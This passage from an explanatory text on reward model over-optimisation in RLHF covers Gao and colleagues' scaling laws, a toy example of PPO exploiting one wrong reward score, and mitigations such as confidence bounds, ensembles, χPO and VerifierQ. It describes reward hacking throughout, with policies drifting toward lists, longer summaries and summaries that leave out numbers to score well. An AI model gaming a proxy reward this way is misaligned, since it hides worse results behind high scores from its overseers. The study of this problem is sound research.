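| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.48 |
| 400 | – | – | 0.02 |

PPO needs much more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to degrade it, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

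The curves show averages, and results for single questions can be quite different. For the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also imperfect, and the experiment measures departures from its scores, not from human opinion.

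### Why the curve turns down

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then raises true quality by a fixed share of the rise in the proxy:

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, each extra proxy point brings 0.75 points of true quality, however far the optimisation goes, so this noise alone would not make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but is not true of very long answers.

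Larger proxies did less harm. For PPO, h fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while g could be held constant across sizes. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times helped less than using four times as many. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

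Less expectedly, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise its gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The team warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### What later work adds

The gold model of 2022 came from the GPT-3 era, but later work finds the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of gold scores. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes, sometimes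 before the end of the first pass over the data.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. They then prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the expected reward by more than

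σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more divergence can't raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, that point is about 13 if p = 1 and 6.4 if p = 0.001.

The team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score of best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a linear fit in log M and 57.1% for one in M. The data therefore strongly support diminishing returns but only weakly support the exact form. Over this range, √log M grows by only 40%.

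Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the exact KL-penalised optimum, but they didn't train a policy. PPO needs far more divergence to achieve the same improvement, so log M isn't a suitable KL budget for PPO.

### A wrong reward and a wrong value

When a value network overrates the worthless completion AE, an online learner corrects the error by writing AE and scoring 0.

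Suppose that the reward model itself gives AE a score of 1.5. An online learner that writes AE receives 1.5, just as it would if the response deserved that score. PPO gives E a positive advantage and makes it more likely, so the mistake appears in more samples each round. The same sampling that corrects a value function's errors also makes PPO good at finding errors in the reward model.

The next table shows the exact optimum under a KL penalty when the reference model writes E after A one time in a thousand and the reward model scores only that completion incorrectly.

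| β | KL divergence | Share of AE | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.05% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 4% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 41% | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 7.50 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.01 |

One wrong score is enough to reproduce the shape Gao and colleagues measured. With a correct reward model, β = 0.1 would have given a true reward of 0.98.

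Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of tokens that are missing from the data, so it handles the first error. It cannot detect the second, because it treats recorded rewards as correct. Suppose a tenth of the recorded completions that start with A continue with E, and the faulty reward model has scored them all at 1.5. With a conservative penalty of α = 0.1, which was small enough for CQL to find BC in the earlier example, the value of E after A settles at about 1.13. This is above the 0.77 for C after B, so the policy produces AE. CQL would avoid AE only if AE were missing from the data.

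The same limit applies to most of the other methods, including ShiQ, whose only protection is its KL penalty. To guard against a wrong reward, a method must be pessimistic about the reward itself.

### Lower confidence bounds

The most direct approach replaces each estimated reward with a cautious one, the estimate minus a margin that depends on the evidence. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for a linear reward model, which multiplies a list of features φ(x, y) by a list of learned weights θ. For a single completion, their lower bound is

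θ · (φ − v) − c √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v))

The matrix Σ measures how much the features differed between the two answers in the training comparisons. The vector v is a reference point, ideally a common kind of answer. The square root is large when a completion differs from v in ways that few comparisons tested, and c shrinks as the data grow. The full method applies the bound to each policy's average features and picks the policy with the highest bound.

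If each completion has its own score, the margin depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose BC has beaten BD in 73 of 100 comparisons, and AE has beaten BD in its only comparison, perhaps because a labeller made a mistake. With BD's score set to 0, BC's fitted score is 1.0. AE's score has no finite best fit, because widening the gap between AE and BD always improves the fit to a perfect record, so suppose the developer caps scores at 3. A policy that maximises these scores writes AE. Subtracting a margin of 4/√(number of comparisons), about two standard errors for evenly matched answers, gives BC a score of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and AE a score of 3 − 4 = −1.

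This margin also addresses a complaint about CQL, whose penalty on a rare token stays the same however much evidence there is about it. BC's margin shrinks with more evidence, and would be 0.04 with 10,000 comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a problem with only four possible answers, the policy that maximises the fitted scores falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to fit the scores. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires data that cover the best policy well, but the data need not cover every policy.

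The proofs assume a linear reward and fixed features, while a real reward model learns its features along with its weights. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including CQL. They treat a whole answer as one action, so its value is its reward, and a conservative penalty applied while fitting human labels makes the reward estimates themselves cautious. This doesn't contradict the AE example, because the penalty can't make those estimates cautious if it is applied afterwards, to scores from a finished reward model.

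### Ensembles

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The scores in this table are invented.

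| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Bad, one model overrates it | 4.0, 0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | −0.32 |
| Bad, all five overrate it | 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

Both conservative rules reject the second answer, which has a higher mean score than the good one, but no rule rejects the third. The variance rule also needs retuning whenever the scale of the scores changes, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

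The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-n by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The two conservative rules showed no over-optimisation for n up to 12,500, but the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy.

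Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The conservative rules reduced it but removed it only when the team added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, the team needed β = 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and performance fell considerably. Since a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, the comparison suggests that training could go further with the ensemble before it did harm.

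Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pre-trained five T5 models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The models' accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical, but when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

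Ensembles of reward models that were pre-trained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Best-of-n summaries chosen by the separately pre-trained ensembles beat the original policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for the other ensembles and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share their errors. Judging the PPO policies with a PaLM 2 model that hadn't seen those preferences revealed more over-optimisation.

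All members of an ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but PPO raised that share to roughly 50% when training against the ensemble, and also against three of its five members individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Disagreement between the models is a good sign of uncertainty in borderline cases, but the models may all extend the same trend to unfamiliar text. Coste and colleagues' labels may have suited ensembles better, since randomly reversed labels tend to produce errors that differ between models, while a preference for lists or longer answers is present in every model's training data.

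Pre-training each reward model separately also takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ways to use less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains one network with three output layers instead of three networks. Under PPO, the gold score fell less than it did with a single reward model, but outputs that share nearly all their parameters are even more likely to share errors.

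### χPO: a stronger penalty on rare text

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) train a single policy without an explicit reward model, as DPO does, but change the penalty. They argue that over-optimisation in offline training happens partly because the algorithms don't make full use of the preference data.

The KL divergence is the average of log z over the policy's answers, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Log z grows slowly as the policy makes an answer more likely relative to the reference. The χ² divergence is based on the average of z itself, which grows faster. In the faulty-reward example, the policy that writes AE 99% of the time has a KL divergence of 7.5 and an average z of about 1,960, compared with 2.0 and 9 for the correct optimum at β = 0.1. CQL's lower bound contains the same χ² divergence, measured from the behaviour policy.

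Their method, χPO, uses both penalties. If the χ² part is half the reference model's average of (z − 1)², repeating DPO's derivation gives

r(x, y) = β (z + log z) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels between two answers to the same prompt, as before, so z + log z takes the place of log z in the DPO loss. The extra term changes the example a great deal:

| β | Share of AE, KL only | True reward, KL only | Share of AE, both penalties | True reward, both penalties |
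|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 0.1% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.57 | 0.4% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.7% | 0.98 |

With both the KL and χ² penalties, AE becomes as common as BC only when β falls to about 0.0005, compared with 0.09 for KL alone. At the larger values of β, the χ² penalty reduces the reward somewhat because it also discourages BC.

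Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO needs only enough data to cover the policy it is compared with, whereas the known guarantees for PPO and DPO require data that covers every policy the network could represent. They also show that adding a supervised loss to DPO, a popular remedy, doesn't achieve this in general. Their guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and they prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences. The experiments compare χPO with DPO on only one task, summarising Reddit posts, so the case for χPO is mostly theoretical.

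The example also favours χPO, because the overrated completion is 200 times rarer than the best one. If BC were as rare as AE, the penalty would suppress both equally. If the reward model overrated something common, such as lists, the penalty would do little until the policy had moved a long way.

### VerifierQ: a conservative checker of mathematics

Developers can also train the scorer itself conservatively. One kind of scorer is a verifier, a model that judges each step of a worked solution so that a system can generate many solutions and keep the best. Developers usually train verifiers by supervised learning on steps labelled correct or incorrect. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024) instead used Q-learning in *VerifierQ*.

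Their verifier treats a whole step as one action. After each step, it gives a probability that the step is correct, which serves as the action value, so one pass through a solution scores all its steps. The values must stay between 0 and 1, so the target is half the usual one:

y = ½ [r + γ V(s′)]

with r = 1 for a correct step, r = 0 for an incorrect one and γ = 0.99. Halving the target has a side effect. Each further step ahead counts 0.495 times as much as the one before, so a reward five steps later has only 3% of the weight of the current one. The method was meant to improve long-range reasoning, but it looks just a few steps ahead.

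A maximum over every possible next step is out of the question, so Qi and colleagues use the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning, written L_τ here. Their conservative term is

α [L_τ₁(Q⁻ − V) − L_τ₂(Q − V)]

averaged over the data, with α = 1, τ₂ = 0.9 and Q⁻ a slow copy of Q. They describe it as pulling inflated values down towards the best values the data support. If both parts use the same steps and the slow copy has caught up, however, the term falls whenever V falls, and more steeply the further τ₁ is below τ₂. On that reading it simply pushes V down, and the gap between the two levels sets how hard.

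For the tests, a generator wrote 256 solutions to each problem in GSM8K and to each of 500 problems from MATH. Each verifier, a TinyLlama model with 1.1 billion parameters, ranked the solutions by their lowest-scoring step. On GSM8K, VerifierQ chose correct solutions more often than the supervised verifier, a majority vote over the answers, or Q-learning without the conservative term. Ordinary Q-learning did about as well as supervised training, so the conservative term seems to account for most of the gain. On MATH, VerifierQ beat the supervised verifier, but every verifier did worse than the majority vote.

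Qi and colleagues report accuracy only as curves, without repeated runs. They also tried five values of τ₁ and used the best for each dataset (0.3 for GSM8K and 0.5 for MATH), which favours VerifierQ. VerifierQ took about 10 hours for one pass over the data, compared with 4 for the supervised verifier.

When key tokens in a solution were replaced with wrong ones in a small qualitative test, VerifierQ generally gave the altered steps lower values than the supervised verifier did. A reward model should behave this way, but the experiments involve only weak optimisation against the verifier. Choosing the best of 256 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5, and the generator never trained against the verifier. PPO could still find mistakes that don't appear in 256 ordinary samples. Wrong labels would also remain a problem, since a program produced the labels and the conservative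 term treats them as correct.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Pessimism helps only if it penalises the answers whose rewards are overestimated. Each method here uses a stand-in for uncertainty to choose what to penalise. Lower confidence bounds use distance in a feature space, ensembles use disagreement between models, and χPO uses rarity under the reference model. An ensemble of five models applies no penalty when all five confidently make the same mistake. χPO may heavily penalise an excellent answer because it is rare under the reference model.

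The evidence supports much of this objection. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed on exactly the errors that all their members shared, and PPO amplified those errors. Pessimism also doesn't help when the labels are wrong. The labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments seem to have consistently rewarded copied sentences, so more data of the same kind would only have made the reward model more certain. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out this source of error.

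An imperfect estimate can still be useful. Ensembles beat single reward models in both studies, and in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty one-twentieth the size was enough when they used an ensemble. The estimate only needs to be right often enough that the policy loses more bad answers than good ones. This is hard to check because the failures occur on text that nobody has labelled.

New labels can settle questions that an uncertainty estimate leaves open. Zhu and colleagues point out that their margin can also guide data collection by showing which comparisons the existing data cover worst. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during PPO. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances from each round add up, splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by h d log k. With the illustrative PPO values,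 two rounds would double the peak from 1.48 to about 2.96, at twice the distance d. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short. Collecting labels this way is slow and expensive, and gives up the main attraction of offline training. Even a developer who can't afford it needs some judgements from outside the reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fresh human ratings and adversarial prompts before anyone trusts a high score.
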